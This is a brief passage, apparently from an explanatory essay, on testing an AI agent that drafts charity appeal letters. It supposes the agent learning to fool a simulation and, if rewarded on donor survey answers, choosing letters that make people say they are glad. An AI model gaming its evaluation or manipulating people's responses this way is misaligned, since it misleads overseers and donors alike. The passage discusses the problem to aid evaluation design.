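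This works only if the system can't also learn to fool the simulation. The charity could ask donors a month later whether they were glad they gave, and compare the answers across letters. But if the charity then rewarded the agent for good answers, the agent would start choosing letters that make people say they are glad, and the charity would need a different test.
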